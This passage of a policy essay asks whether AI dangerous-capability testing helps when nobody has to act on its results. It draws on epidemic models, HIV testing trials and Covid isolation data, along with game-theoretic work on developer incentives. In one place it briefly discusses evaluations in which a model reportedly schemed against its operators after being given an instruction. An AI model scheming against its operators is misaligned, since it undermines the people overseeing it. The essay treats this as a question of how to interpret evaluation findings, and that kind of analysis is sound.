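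Withholding details, as Bowen and colleagues' proposal allows, hides the prompts and methods that an attacker could copy, but it leaves the model's name public, which is all an attacker needs to choose that model. Keeping the name secret as well would deprive customers, journalists and many defenders of the warning, and so reduce the pressure on the developer to act.

### A clean result may lead people to relax

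Testers may also find nothing. A clean result can lead people to drop precautions that they would otherwise have kept, and if the test missed a real capability, harm goes up. (People may also take less care after a positive result, as some epidemic models assume.)

In the earlier worked example, a test can increase expected harm if the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The payoffs stay at 30 for openly releasing a safe model, −70 for openly releasing a dangerous one and 5 for restricting either. Without a test, open release has an expected payoff of −10, so a developer that bears all the harm restricts the model and expected harm is zero. If the developer has a test that misses one dangerous model in five and never flags a safe one, it releases the model openly after a clean result. Its expected payoff then rises from 5 to 14, but expected harm also rises, from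 0 to 8.

In this case, the developer has accepted some risk in return for a larger benefit. Nobody has made a mistake, and society might agree with the choice. Proper false reassurance requires people to trust the test more than they should. Suppose the test misses three in four dangerous models. One in three of the models that pass would then be dangerous, and a careful developer would ignore the clean result and keep the restriction. A developer that treated the result as proof of safety would release the model, with an expected payoff of −2.5 and expected harm of 30.

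Both cases depend on precautions that would have existed without the test. When the probability of danger was 0.2, the developer would have released the model openly anyway, so the test that misses one in five cut expected harm from 20 to 4. A developer already determined to release has few precautions to drop, so false reassurance is a bigger worry with careful developers, and with governments or customers who would otherwise have insisted on safeguards. The best defence is to keep some precautions whatever the result because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, no test can prove a capability absent.

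### Relying on somebody else's precautions

People may also relax because they expect someone else to handle the problem. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this with two companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A generalist builds an AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer still. The companies share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount of work.

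In the paper's numerical example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. A regulator then requires the specialist alone to ensure a level of at least 0.49, slightly below the existing level. The generalist can now invest nothing, because it knows the specialist will supply the full 0.49 rather than lose the business. The product's safety level falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

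The loss of safety here is tiny, and a floor at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, under these cost assumptions, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever the companies share revenue. They also find that regulating both companies can work much better. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the final product doubles safety and leaves both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

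This result comes only from a theoretical model, and because it concerns safety standards rather than test findings, it applies to testing only by analogy. If a law required companies that build products on an AI model to test them for dangerous capabilities, the model's developer might do less testing of its own. The same could happen if a government institute tested the developer's models. In either case, a weak check might replace a better one instead of adding to it.

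Outside checks can also make developers more careful. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models journalists and other commentators who advise users on whether to adopt an AI system. Commentators can either pay to investigate, and then always give correct advice, or save the money and guess. Developers choose whether to build safely, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. Within each group, people tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

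With the values Balabanova and colleagues use, a developer earns 4 when users adopt its product, minus 0.5 if it makes the product safe. If commentators investigate, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because users avoid its product. If commentators guess and are wrong half the time, a safe developer averages 1.5 and an unsafe one averages 2, unless a regulator punishes it. Good reporting can therefore support safe development even when regulators do nothing, but careless reporting rewards unsafe developers. This resembles false reassurance, because users adopt unsafe products on advice that nobody checked.

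Commentators investigate only if they expect to gain more than they would by guessing. When all users follow their advice, the cost of investigating must be less than the chance that a guess is wrong, multiplied by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. With a reward of 5, a penalty of 1 and guesses that are wrong half the time, the cost must be below 3. When Balabanova and colleagues made the reward for accuracy low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Published test results would lower the cost of investigating, which is an argument for publishing findings even if nobody has to act on them.

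The evidence is again theoretical. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles, but each was shown the payoffs and told to maximise its own, so the results are weak evidence of how real journalists or companies would behave. More seriously, their theoretical model, like Tsoy's model of customers, leaves out harm to people who never use the product.

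### Inaction may become normal

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Leicht argues that findings without consequences can weaken later ones. Developers were publishing worrying test results but releasing the models anyway. In his view, the public and policymakers were getting used to this, and each such release would make the next finding easier to ignore. He imagines a later debate about whether test results should decide if a model can be released. Opponents would point out that testers had raised concerns about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway and that nothing terrible happened.

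Leicht thinks testers have put themselves in a difficult position. If their results show serious danger now, they should be demanding that developers stop, and the lack of oversight is a scandal. If the results are only an early sign of where the technology is heading, as he believes, dramatic publicity about current models will make people discount a warning that deserves attention.

The incentives still favour dramatic findings. Frightening results get press coverage, and they can help the developer, because a model that could assist a hacker is evidently a capable one. Leicht believes developers have skilfully used such results for publicity. Such publicity could speed up the development of risky models, and it exposes testers to the charge that they are part of the marketing. Opponents can add that the same funders often support both the testing organisations and the groups that lobby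 for mandatory tests.

Many results can also be read in opposite ways, which Leicht compares to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Suppose testers give a model a certain instruction and report that it then schemed against its operators. Worried readers notice the scheming, and sceptics notice the instruction. Leicht thinks the worried readers can be mistaken because a model may be able to do something alarming simply because it is more capable in general. Sceptics can be mistaken too, since people also give models bad instructions in ordinary use. These conflicting readings make it hard to agree on a threshold that would trigger a restriction. Leicht would like testers to say more about how often models misbehave without being pushed, and how much real harm a capability would add.

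His prediction about inaction is plausible, but he offers no data on whether people have become less responsive. The US government's order of June 2026 is some evidence against it, since officials were still willing to impose severe restrictions after years of voluntary ones. But the order is only one case, and no capability test prompted it.

Some loss of alarm would also be reasonable. If developers release several models after worrying findings and no harm follows, that is evidence that the findings exaggerated the danger, though it is weak evidence when the feared disaster is rare. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every flagged model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe or that none carries any risk. After five releases without a catastrophe, she should still put the probability of the 10% risk at about 37%, so it would be a mistake to treat those releases as proof that there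 is no risk.

Leicht proposes attaching a clear recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and stating whether the result concerns the current model or future ones. The testers need not make the recommendation themselves. A developer could still ignore the recommendation, but others could check whether anyone had predicted harm from that model, which would make it harder to dismiss later warnings as another false alarm.

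## What do epidemic models say about testing without isolation?

Testing someone for an infectious disease doesn't stop them from passing it on, just as detecting a dangerous capability doesn't restrict the AI model that has it. Epidemiologists and economists have modelled what happens when people learn their infection status and nobody makes them isolate. In the simplest models, testing without isolation has no effect. In models where people react to their results, testing can make an epidemic worse, but only if those who test positive care very little about infecting others.

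### If behaviour stays fixed

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. If R0 is the reproduction number without any intervention, testing and isolation reduce it to roughly

The average number of people each infected person infects, R, can be modeled as R = R0 × (1 − share of infections detected × share of detected people who isolate × share of their transmission that isolation prevents), where R0 is the value of R without isolation. If no detected people isolate, R equals R0 regardless of how many infections testing detects.

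With an R0 of 2.5, R falls below 1 only if the product of the three shares is more than 0.6.

| Infections detected | Detected people who isolate | Transmission prevented | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 1.49 |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 1.38 |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 100% | 60% | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 2.50 |

Starting from the values in the first row, perfect detection lowers R only to 1.38, while persuading three-quarters of detected people to isolate lowers it to just below 1. If nobody isolates, R stays at 2.5 however many infections the tests find. The formula has the same structure as the product rule for AI findings, and it can also overstate a test's effect, because people with bad symptoms may be the most likely to isolate, and many of them would have stayed in bed without a test.

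The last of the three shares depends on how quickly people get their results. If people are equally infectious throughout a ten-day period and get their results after four days, even perfect isolation from then on prevents only 60% of their transmission. The fourth row of the table shows this case, in which everyone who tests positive isolates and the epidemic still grows.

Isolation can prevent many infections even if it doesn't bring R below 1. In the standard model of an epidemic that confers immunity, about 89% of the population is eventually infected if R is 2.5, and about 57% if R is 1.49. Getting half of detected people to isolate therefore prevents more than a third of infections.

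### When people choose whether to get tested

*A Behaviour and Disease Model of Testing and Isolation* (Ryan, Hickson and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed version of this calculation. In the model, some people intend to get tested if they develop symptoms and others don't. People can gain this intention from one another, in response to the threat of illness, or spontaneously, and they can also lose it. Those who test positive isolate, which makes them 75% less infectious.

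With the paper's values, R is 3.84 without testing. Isolation can reduce it by at most

4.15 × 0.82 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 2.30,

where 4.15 is the number of people whom someone with symptoms would infect, 0.82 is the share of infected people who develop symptoms, 0.9 is the effectiveness of testing and 0.75 is the cut in infectiousness. Effectiveness covers whether people can get a test as well as whether it is accurate. Even if everyone always intended to get tested, isolation alone would leave R at 1.54.

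At the start of an outbreak, far fewer people have that intention, about 18% according to the model's equations. With that share, R falls only from 3.84 to 3.28. More than half of this reduction comes from a separate assumption that people willing to get tested are also careful enough to halve their own risk of infection. If they take no extra care and don't isolate after a positive result, testing has no effect on R.

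Testing without isolation has no benefit in this model, but it does no harm either. It would do harm only if people became less careful when they got their results.

### How knowing could raise deaths

*The Macroeconomics of Testing and Quarantining* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) showed how this could happen. In the paper's first version, from May 2020, people decide each week how much to work and shop. They come into contact with others through both activities, and also in ways they don't control. Recovery brings immunity, and tests are always accurate.

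Without tests, nobody in the model knows whether they are susceptible, infected or immune. Anyone could be susceptible, so everyone cuts back on work and shopping. Infected people do too, and their caution protects others even though they are only trying to protect themselves.

Testing removes that accidental protection. People who learn that they are infected return to normal activity because further exposure can't hurt them. Those who learn that they are still susceptible become more careful, because they can no longer hope that they have already had the disease. (The opposite concern, discussed in the previous section, was that a clean result would make people relax.) Infections rise or fall depending on which change in behavior has the larger effect.

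In the untested economy, everyone's consumption falls by about 10% at the worst point. In the economy where everyone knows their status, susceptible people cut theirs by about 16% and infected people don't cut theirs at all. (One sentence in the paper appears to swap the labels of the two economies, but its later results confirm a fall of 10.2% without testing.)

A rough calculation shows why the extra caution isn't enough. The number of risky meetings at work and in shops depends on the activity of infected people multiplied by the activity of susceptible people. If, without testing, both groups cut back by 10%, risky meetings fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of their normal level. If, with testing, only susceptible people cut back, by 16%, risky meetings fall to 1 × 0.84 = 0.84, so testing makes them slightly more common. In the full model, infections and deaths are also higher when everyone knows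 their status.

This result compares two extremes, one in which everyone always knows their status and one in which nobody ever does. Eichenbaum and colleagues did not report a case in which the government tests part of the population and quarantines nobody. They describe the course of the epidemic as quite similar in the two economies, which suggests that the harm from testing was modest. The pattern was much the same when they assumed that people valued their own lives less.

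The economists still summarized their results as showing that testing without quarantine can worsen an epidemic, and that message reached a wider audience. Kellogg Insight's *The Wrong Way to Ramp Up COVID-19 Testing* (2020), published by the university where two of the economists worked, warned that testing without containment could backfire.

### What quarantine adds

Eichenbaum and colleagues then added quarantine to their model. Each week, the government brings another 2% of the untested population into a testing programme and retests everyone in the programme weekly until they recover or die. After a year, 38% of the population takes a test every week.

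Under what the paper calls smart containment, people who test positive may not work or shop, and the government brings them what they need. Deaths fall from 0.17% of the population to 0.10%, which would save about a quarter of a million lives in the United States. Consumption also falls less, by 4.2% at the worst point instead of 10.2%, because everyone else has less to fear.

Under strict containment, people who test positive have no contact with anyone, and deaths fall to 0.017% of the population, a tenth of the level without testing. The difference is large because two-thirds of transmission in the model happens outside work and shops. With the paper's values, an infected person would infect about one other person through those contacts alone, so smart containment can't push R much below 1 while most people are susceptible, however good the testing is. Eichenbaum and colleagues accept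 that strict containment would be very difficult to enforce, and treat its benefits as an upper limit.

Smart containment still helps if it begins in week 17 instead of week 1, but it saves far fewer lives. Strict containment has to continue for much longer than smart containment. After about a year of smart containment, enough people have become immune for the government to stop without causing a new surge. Under strict containment, most people never catch the virus and so don't become immune. The epidemic could therefore return if the government stops before there is a vaccine or an effective treatment.

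Containment is more valuable when immunity is only temporary. Eichenbaum and colleagues modeled immunity that lasts two years on average, based on research on the related SARS virus. Without containment, more than 0.4% of the population dies within ten years, compared with about 0.1% under smart containment.

In this model, the harm from information looks small compared with the benefit of compulsory isolation, but the two results come from different amounts of testing, so the comparison isn't precise. The model also assumes that without a quarantine, infected people do nothing to protect others. It therefore leaves out voluntary isolation, which is the closest parallel to a developer's voluntary restriction.

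### Whether the result survived revision

The result about testing alone became less prominent in later versions of the paper. In August 2020, Eichenbaum and colleagues still reported more infections and deaths when everyone knew their status, but they left this out of the abstract. They instead emphasised that information makes people's behaviour more varied, as some become more careful and others less. They expected this pattern to hold with imperfect tests or partly altruistic people, but said it would weaken if tests were less informative or people more altruistic.

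In the April 2021 revision, Eichenbaum and colleagues no longer reported a case of testing without quarantine. They added masks and social distancing to the model, refitted it to US deaths, and examined how these precautions interact with quarantine. With quarantine and 2% of the untested population joining the testing programme each week, deaths in the model fell from 0.18% of the population to 0.06%.

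Dropping the result did not refute it. Infected people in the 2021 model still have no personal reason to hold back, so the mechanism remains, but the size of its effect could be quite different. Work and shopping accounted for a third of transmission in the earlier versions, but in the 2021 version they account for five-sixths of it at the start of the epidemic. People's choices about these activities therefore matter more, which could strengthen the effects of both recklessness and caution. Neither the August revision nor the final one gives a reason to treat the original result as more than a possibility.

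In the 2021 version, masks and distancing without testing and quarantine mostly delay deaths instead of preventing them, because the virus eventually reaches many of the people who avoided it at first. The delay is valuable if the government uses it to build up testing and quarantine. When only 0.25% of the untested population joins the programme each week and people find precautions burdensome, quarantine reduces deaths from 0.20% to 0.17%. When precautions are easy and people use them more, it reduces deaths from 0.18% to 0.10%.

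### How selfish people would have to be

The May 2020 result depends on infected people ignoring the harm they do to others. The same externality leads a developer to undervalue a test, but it is most extreme here because the infected person suffers none of the harm of infecting someone else.

The earlier calculation suggests that if people who test positive have modest concern for others, testing could reduce risky meetings rather than increase them. Risky meetings were at 0.81 of their normal level without testing and 0.84 with it. If people who tested positive cut their activity by about 4%, the second figure would also be 0.81, and the harm from testing would disappear. If they cut it by half, risky meetings would fall to 0.42, about half the level without testing. The real gain would be smaller, because susceptible people would relax a little as the danger fell. The calculation also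 covers only work and shopping.

People needn't all be equally concerned. A few infected people who stay at home completely could make up for many who carry on as normal. Models can't show how many people would stay at home, and trials and surveys of people who took real tests are a better guide.

Deb, Pai and colleagues (2022), in *Testing alone is insufficient*, also take a pessimistic view of testing, but they keep the assumption of selfishness. In their model, each person estimates the probability, b, that she is already infected, based on her symptoms and recent contacts. If she goes out, she earns a wage, w, but risks catching the virus if she doesn't already have it. If k is the expected cost of that risk to an uninfected person, her gain from going out is

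w − (1 − b) × k.

The more likely a person is to be infected already, the less she has to lose by going out. With a wage of 100 and k at 150, someone who puts her chance of infection at 5% loses 42.5 by going out, so she stays at home. Someone who puts it at 50% gains 25, so she goes out. If 80 people in 100 have a 5% chance of being infected and the other 20 have a 50% chance, half of those who go out are infected, compared with 14% of the whole group.

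Deb and colleagues show that, without payments or penalties, no amount of testing can bring the infection rate among people who go out below the rate in the whole population. This is partly because people in the model decide whether to go out before they get their test results, so the results can't change what they do unless money depends on them. The paper therefore provides no independent evidence that people who test positive would ignore the danger to others.

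More usefully, the paper describes how a government can get people to isolate without ordering them to. It can pay people who test positive to stay at home, and add a premium to wages if healthy people are too frightened to work. If it tests only some of those who stay at home, the payment for a positive result has to be larger. With k at 150 and a one-in-ten chance of a test, the payment would be 1,500. Alternatively, the government can test people at work, where those who test positive lose their wages and those who test negative sometimes get a bonus. Deb and colleagues find that testing at work is cheaper when pay is low relative to the danger.

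Deb and colleagues warn that generous payments for staying at home might tempt people to get infected on purpose. Lost wages might discourage people from getting tested, but nobody in Deb and colleagues' model can refuse a test. The government also chooses whom to test in Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, so neither paper shows what happens when people can avoid the consequences of a result by not getting tested.

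### What everyone else learns

So far, the information has mattered mainly to the person who takes the test. Test results also tell the public how widespread and how deadly a disease is. Eichenbaum and colleagues leave this out, because people in their model already know the true state of the epidemic. In Furno (2020), in *The Testing Multiplier*, people have to judge it from official figures. They estimate their risk of death as

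(recorded deaths ÷ recorded cases) × (detected active infections ÷ population) × how contagious the disease is.

More testing can raise this estimate even if the real danger hasn't changed. Suppose a country has recorded 1,000 cases and 50 deaths, and knows of 100 active infections. Extra tests then find another 100. The apparent death rate among cases falls from 5% to about 4.5%, because the 50 deaths are now spread over 1,100 known cases, but the apparent risk of infection doubles. Multiplied together, these changes raise the perceived risk of death by about 80%.

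Frightened people work and go out less, which hurts the economy but slows the virus. Over time, isolating more infected people also makes the epidemic smaller, so the perceived risk can fall again. Furno finds that extra testing followed by imperfect isolation consistently reduces infections and deaths. The extra testing may damage the economy unless the government tests a large share of the population every day, because small-scale testing can reveal more of the epidemic without bringing it under control.

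Data from the United States offer some evidence that people respond to such figures. Furno compared perceived risk with people's movements across states from January to September 2020. With adjustments for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes, a one standard deviation rise in perceived risk was associated with a fall in activity of about 0.12 standard deviations. In a comparison of counties that also adjusted for changes within each state, such as lockdowns, the fall was about 0.04. The relationship is fairly weak, and local events could still explain part of it.

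Furno's model also assumes, without testing it, that people are selfish. People who test positive stop protecting themselves, and only the isolation policy limits their activity. If fear has led untested people to cut their activity by 10%, a positive test reduces someone's activity further only if isolation cuts it by more than 10%. Very weak isolation could therefore bring back the problem that Eichenbaum and colleagues described, although in Furno's model a positive result can also make other people more careful.

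The detail of the information matters too. Furno compares a population that sees only average figures with one in which young and old people see figures for their own age group. When the model is fitted to Covid-19 in the United States, the separate figures reduce deaths by 30% and halve economic losses. Older people, who face most of the danger, take more care, while younger people return to work. This benefit comes from people protecting themselves, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of those who test positive.

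## What happened when people were tested and isolation was weak, and does it carry over to AI?

The theoretical result that testing can worsen an epidemic depends on people dropping their caution once they know they are infected. HIV is a good case for checking this because, for decades, people who learned they had it have decided for themselves how careful to be with their partners. Two randomised trials found signs that some of these people took more risks, but a larger number of studies, most with weaker designs, found that people took fewer risks after learning they were infected.

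### Two trials in which a positive result led to more risk

In *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behaviour*, Gong (2015) reanalysed a trial in Kenya and Tanzania that randomly assigned people to HIV testing and followed up six months later. Before any testing, participants estimated how likely they were to have HIV. Gong measured risky sex by counting new cases of gonorrhoea and chlamydia, because people catch these only through unprotected sex with an infected partner and lab results don't depend on what participants are willing to admit.

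The effect of an HIV test depended on whether the result surprised the person. The main figures here come from Offsetting Behaviour's *risky diagnoses* (2016), a blog post that quotes the introduction of Gong's paper at length. People who had thought they were at low risk and then learned they had HIV were 10.5 percentage points more likely to catch one of the two infections than untested people with HIV who had held similar beliefs. People who had expected to test positive but tested negative were 5 points less likely to catch one than a matching untested group. When the result agreed with what people already believed, Gong found no significant change. His explanation is that self-interest mostly outweighed concern for others, because someone who already has HIV has "nothing to lose", while someone who has escaped it has more reason to be careful.

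These effects work in opposite directions, so the overall result depends on how many people get each kind of surprise. Gong used survey data on beliefs and infection from three countries to simulate a testing programme. In the simulation, new HIV infections fell in Kenya and Zambia but rose in Mozambique. When he added early treatment with antiretroviral drugs, which make people with HIV much less infectious, infections fell sharply in all three. An earlier draft, *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behavior* (2011), reported a simulated 30% rise in infections. Gong warns that such simulations need strong assumptions, and the change between versions supports this warning.

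Baird, Gong and colleagues (2014), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of HIV Testing*, ran a trial in Zomba, a district of southern Malawi. They randomly chose 52 of 88 areas, where nurses and counsellors visited young women's homes in mid-2009 to offer tests for HIV, genital herpes and syphilis. About ten months later, the team offered tests in all 88 areas. The sample was 1,948 women, who were unmarried and aged 13 to 22 when the researchers first listed them. Of those offered a test, 98% accepted.

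Across the whole sample, testing had no significant effect on HIV or herpes. The trial could have detected a rise in herpes of 2.7 percentage points, from a base of 7.4%, so a large overall effect is unlikely. But among the 73 women with HIV, 25.5% of those in the control areas had herpes at the end of the trial, and the rate was 23 percentage points higher among those who had learned ten months earlier that they had HIV. The gap was wider for women who had said at the start that they had no chance of being infected.

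The group of 73 women is very small, with about 40 in the control areas and about 33 who had learned their status early. Without the analysis's weights, the effect amounts to about eight extra women with herpes. The effect is significant only at the 10% level when it is not adjusted for age, schooling and sexual history.

Another difficulty is that nobody tested the control group for HIV or herpes at the start. Baird and colleagues therefore had to use the women's HIV status at the end, by which time about eight of the 40 had probably caught HIV during the trial. They recalculated the effect under the most extreme assumptions about those eight and got a range of 22 to 33 points, so the missing HIV tests alone can't explain the result. But herpes is lifelong, so some of the gap could come from women who already had it and happened to live in the areas that got early tests.

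The follow-up survey also casts some doubt on the idea that these women felt they had nothing to lose, because 43% of those who had tested positive said there was no chance that they had HIV. Two other studies in Malawi found about the same. Some of these women may not have wanted to tell an interviewer, but any who truly disbelieved the result can't have been reacting to it in the way Gong describes.

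The Kenya and Tanzania analysis was larger, with 465 HIV-positive people, but its key finding comes from the smaller number who were surprised by their test results. The Malawi trial studied different people and a different infection, which counts in its favour, but it isn't an independent replication because Gong worked on both studies.

### Studies that found the opposite

*Meta-Analysis of High-Risk Sexual Behavior* (Marks, Crepaz and colleagues, 2005) combined 11 findings from the United States between 1988 and 2003. Six compared people who knew they had HIV with people who had it and didn't know. The other five compared the same people before and after diagnosis. In all 11, unprotected sex was less common among people who knew. On average it was 53% less common, and 68% less common counting only sex with partners who did not already have HIV.

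Later studies found the same pattern. *Sexual behaviour change following HIV testing services* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 76 studies from the 2010s and found that people were 65% more likely to use condoms after a positive diagnosis than before it. *Impact of HIV testing and treatment services on risky sexual behaviour* (George, Beckett and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 20,048 people in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and found that the odds of inconsistent condom use were about a third lower among those with a positive diagnosis.

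Most of this evidence is self-reported and comes from studies without random assignment. An exception is Thornton's *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, which randomly varied how much people in rural Malawi were paid to collect their HIV results. Without payment, 34% collected them, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. Sexually active people with HIV who learned their status were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who didn't. This randomised result contradicts the other two, but buying condoms isn't the same as using them, and Baird and colleagues suspect that people may buy them partly to please the researchers.

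### Why self-reports and infections may disagree

The trial in Kenya and Tanzania recorded both reported behaviour and infections in the same people. Participants who were offered a test later reported less unprotected sex with casual partners than those who were not, but they had just as many sexually transmitted infections. Gong found suggestive evidence that the counselling had made people more reluctant to admit to risky sex. Counselling about condoms may change what people do, what they tell interviewers, or both.

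Tiwari and colleagues' review gives another reason for caution. Condom use rose almost as much after a negative result (63%) as after a positive one (65%), although the figure for negative results was much less certain. Such similar increases would be surprising if the result itself caused the change. Counselling could explain them, and so could the timing of tests, since people may get tested after an unusually risky period and would have taken fewer risks afterwards anyway.

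Self-reports still have some value. Marks and colleagues cite American studies of couples in which only one partner had HIV, and the partners' accounts of condom use agreed about 90% of the time. They also describe four studies that measured infections instead of asking about sex. In New Orleans, new gonorrhoea cases were 50% lower among patients who knew they had HIV than among those who didn't. After people learned they had HIV, diagnoses of sexually transmitted diseases fell by 11% in Miami and 73% in London, and gonorrhoea fell by 54% among women in Rwanda. None of these studies randomised who learned their status, and people often go to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases after a period of unusually high risk, so their infections might have fallen anyway.

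Infections can also mislead by overstating HIV transmission. A person who catches gonorrhoea or herpes has had unprotected sex with a partner who had it, but may not have exposed an uninfected person to HIV. People with HIV sometimes choose partners who also have it, which is one of the behaviours researchers call sero-adaptive. Malekinejad, Jimsheleishvili and colleagues (2022) reviewed such behaviour among men who have sex with men. A man who does this may catch more infections while passing HIV to fewer people. The figures from Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens, because unprotected sex fell more with partners who didn't already have HIV.

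Most people who learn they have HIV probably become more careful or don't change much, but some who get an unexpected result may become less careful. The randomised evidence on this second group is too thin to show how large the effect is, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that a positive result always makes people safer.

### Slovakia tested almost everyone and made people quarantine

Slovakia's mass testing for Covid-19 in autumn 2020 shows what testing can do when isolation is compulsory. *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort et al., 2021) describes three rounds: a pilot in four counties in late October, a nationwide round a week later, and another round a week after that in 45 of the 79 counties. People aged 10 to 65, and older people with jobs, could take part, and 83% to 87% of them did. The country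 carried out nearly 5.3 million rapid tests and found about 50,000 infections.

Participation was nominally voluntary, but anyone without a negative test had to quarantine for ten days, as did people who tested positive, their households and their recent contacts (Kahanec, Lafférs and Schmidpeter, 2021, *The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19*). Employees also needed a certificate to enter their workplace. The police made random checks, and people who broke the rules faced fines.

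In the 45 counties with two national rounds, the share of tests that came back positive fell by 58% in one week. Testing doesn't account for all of that fall, because in the weeks before, the government had closed secondary schools, restaurants and bars, banned gatherings of more than six people, and imposed a lockdown on non-essential movement. Pavelka and colleagues say they can't separate the effects, but note that a month of lockdown in the United Kingdom that November cut infections by only about 30%. In their simulation of one county, testing and restrictions together reduced infections between the first two rounds by 70% if whole households had to quarantine, and by 22% if they didn't.

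The test results are also an imperfect measure, because part of the fall comes from a change in who took the test. People who tested positive in the first round, and their contacts, were in quarantine during the second, so they were missing from its count.

Kahanec and colleagues avoided this by using cases from routine testing. After the first national round, the government announced that only districts where at least 0.7% of tests were positive would test again. Nobody knew the cut-off in advance, so the researchers could compare 41 districts that tested twice with 27 that tested once, leaving out the pilot districts. All were under the same national restrictions. Two weeks after the second round, infections were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. The effect peaked at around day 15 and had disappeared by the end of the third week.

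Districts with bad first results might have improved anyway, but the findings were similar when the researchers kept only districts close to the cut-off. The study compares two rounds of testing with one, so it doesn't measure the benefit of testing once over never testing. The measured benefit also includes the effect of quarantining people who skipped the second test, so it can't show what effect the test results would have had without the quarantine. A new, larger wave began at the end of November, after the lockdown had ended. Kahanec and colleagues conclude that the country would have needed to retest regularly for a lasting effect.

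### How many people isolate when the law doesn't require it

Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, analysed 37 national surveys from March 2020 to January 2021, with 74,699 responses from 45,957 people. Of those who had recently had Covid-19 symptoms, 42.5% said they had stayed at home for the whole time the rules required. The figure was 51.8% in the last survey, but that comes from only 83 people. Young people, men, key workers, parents and people short of money were less likely to comply.

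These are the corrected figures. According to a notice under the same title, *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (2022), the researchers had failed to identify some repeat respondents and put some people in the wrong socioeconomic grade. They reran the analysis, and both they and the journal consider the main findings reliable.

The respondents to this survey had symptoms, but only 18% had asked for a test, and many respondents may have thought they had a cold. The survey therefore doesn't show that positive tests fail to make people isolate, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

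Later surveys in England are much more relevant to the question because they covered people who had tested positive, and the legal duty to isolate ended during the surveys, on 24 February 2022. The Independent's *Only half of people with Covid fully self-isolating since rule change* reports that the share who fully isolated fell from 80% in February, when the law required it, to 64%, and then to 53% in the second half of March, when the government only advised it. The Office for National Statistics (2022), which ran the surveys, found in its final release that the share was still about half.

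A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2.5, in which testing finds 90% of infections and isolation prevents 90% of a person's transmission. If 80% of detected people isolate, the reproduction number falls to 0.88 and the epidemic shrinks. If 53% do, it falls only to 1.43 and the epidemic grows. (This treats people who isolate partially as if they didn't isolate at all, so it overstates the difference.)

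The decline may not be entirely due to the change in the law. The government lifted all its remaining restrictions on the same day, which may have persuaded people that the danger had passed. Even so, about half of infected people stayed at home when the law didn't require it and they had little to gain personally. They were far less selfish than the epidemic models assume, and by the reasoning in the previous section, this much voluntary isolation would be more than enough to stop testing from doing net harm.

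It is also less than people had said they would do. While the duty was still in force, about seven in ten told the Office for National Statistics that they would keep isolating without it. The later surveys questioned different people, but the gap is a reason for caution about relying on stated intentions, including frontier safety policies that nobody enforces.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

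All these studies were about disease, so applying their results to AI relies on an analogy that is stronger in some respects than in others.

The closest similarity is that an infected person who goes out and a developer that releases a dangerous model both leave most of the harm to others. The English surveys suggest that people in this position often hold back anyway. But isolation kept most of them at home for a few days, whereas restricting a leading model can cost a company a large part of its revenue for as long as the restriction lasts. A company also faces pressure from investors and rivals, and employees who want to be cautious can lose the argument.

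The comparison with AI is limited by the difference in numbers. Slovakia needed about 20,000 health professionals and 40,000 soldiers and volunteers for its testing. Only about a dozen companies, all publicly known, published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, so supervising them should be far easier than supervising a population. But averages mean much less in a small group. If half of 50,000 infected people isolate, they prevent roughly half of the transmission. If five of ten developers restrict a capability, the harm may hardly fall, because a determined user, unlike a virus, can seek out one of the other five. Human isolation rates therefore can't simply be used in the product rule for AI.

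AI testing also differs in who runs the tests. In Malawi, trained nurses and counsellors tested the women, and in Slovakia medical staff took the swabs. AI developers usually design and run their own tests and set their own thresholds. In the HIV research, participants reported safer behaviour, but their infections did not fall. A developer's report that it has strengthened its safeguards is also a self-report, so it may be unreliable in the same way. The equivalent of a laboratory test would be an outsider trying to get round those safeguards, or a count of actual misuse.

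A positive HIV test has no commercial value, and stigma gives people a reason to hide it. A finding that an AI model has dangerous capabilities can, as Leicht argues, be good publicity for the model. This makes developers more willing to publish their findings than patients would be to disclose a test result, but the same finding that calls for a restriction may also make ignoring it more profitable. People in the disease studies had no such incentive, so the studies may make voluntary restraint look easier than it is for a developer.

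The other large difference is that people with Covid-19 usually stop being infectious within a couple of weeks, so even late or partial isolation is needed only for a limited time. An AI model's capability remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy of its weights. HIV is closer to this because it is lifelong, but drugs can make people with HIV much less infectious even if they take no other precautions. That was why early treatment prevented the rise in infections in Gong's simulation. The nearest equivalent for AI is a defence that works whatever the developer does, such as fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit.

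### What would count as dropping caution?

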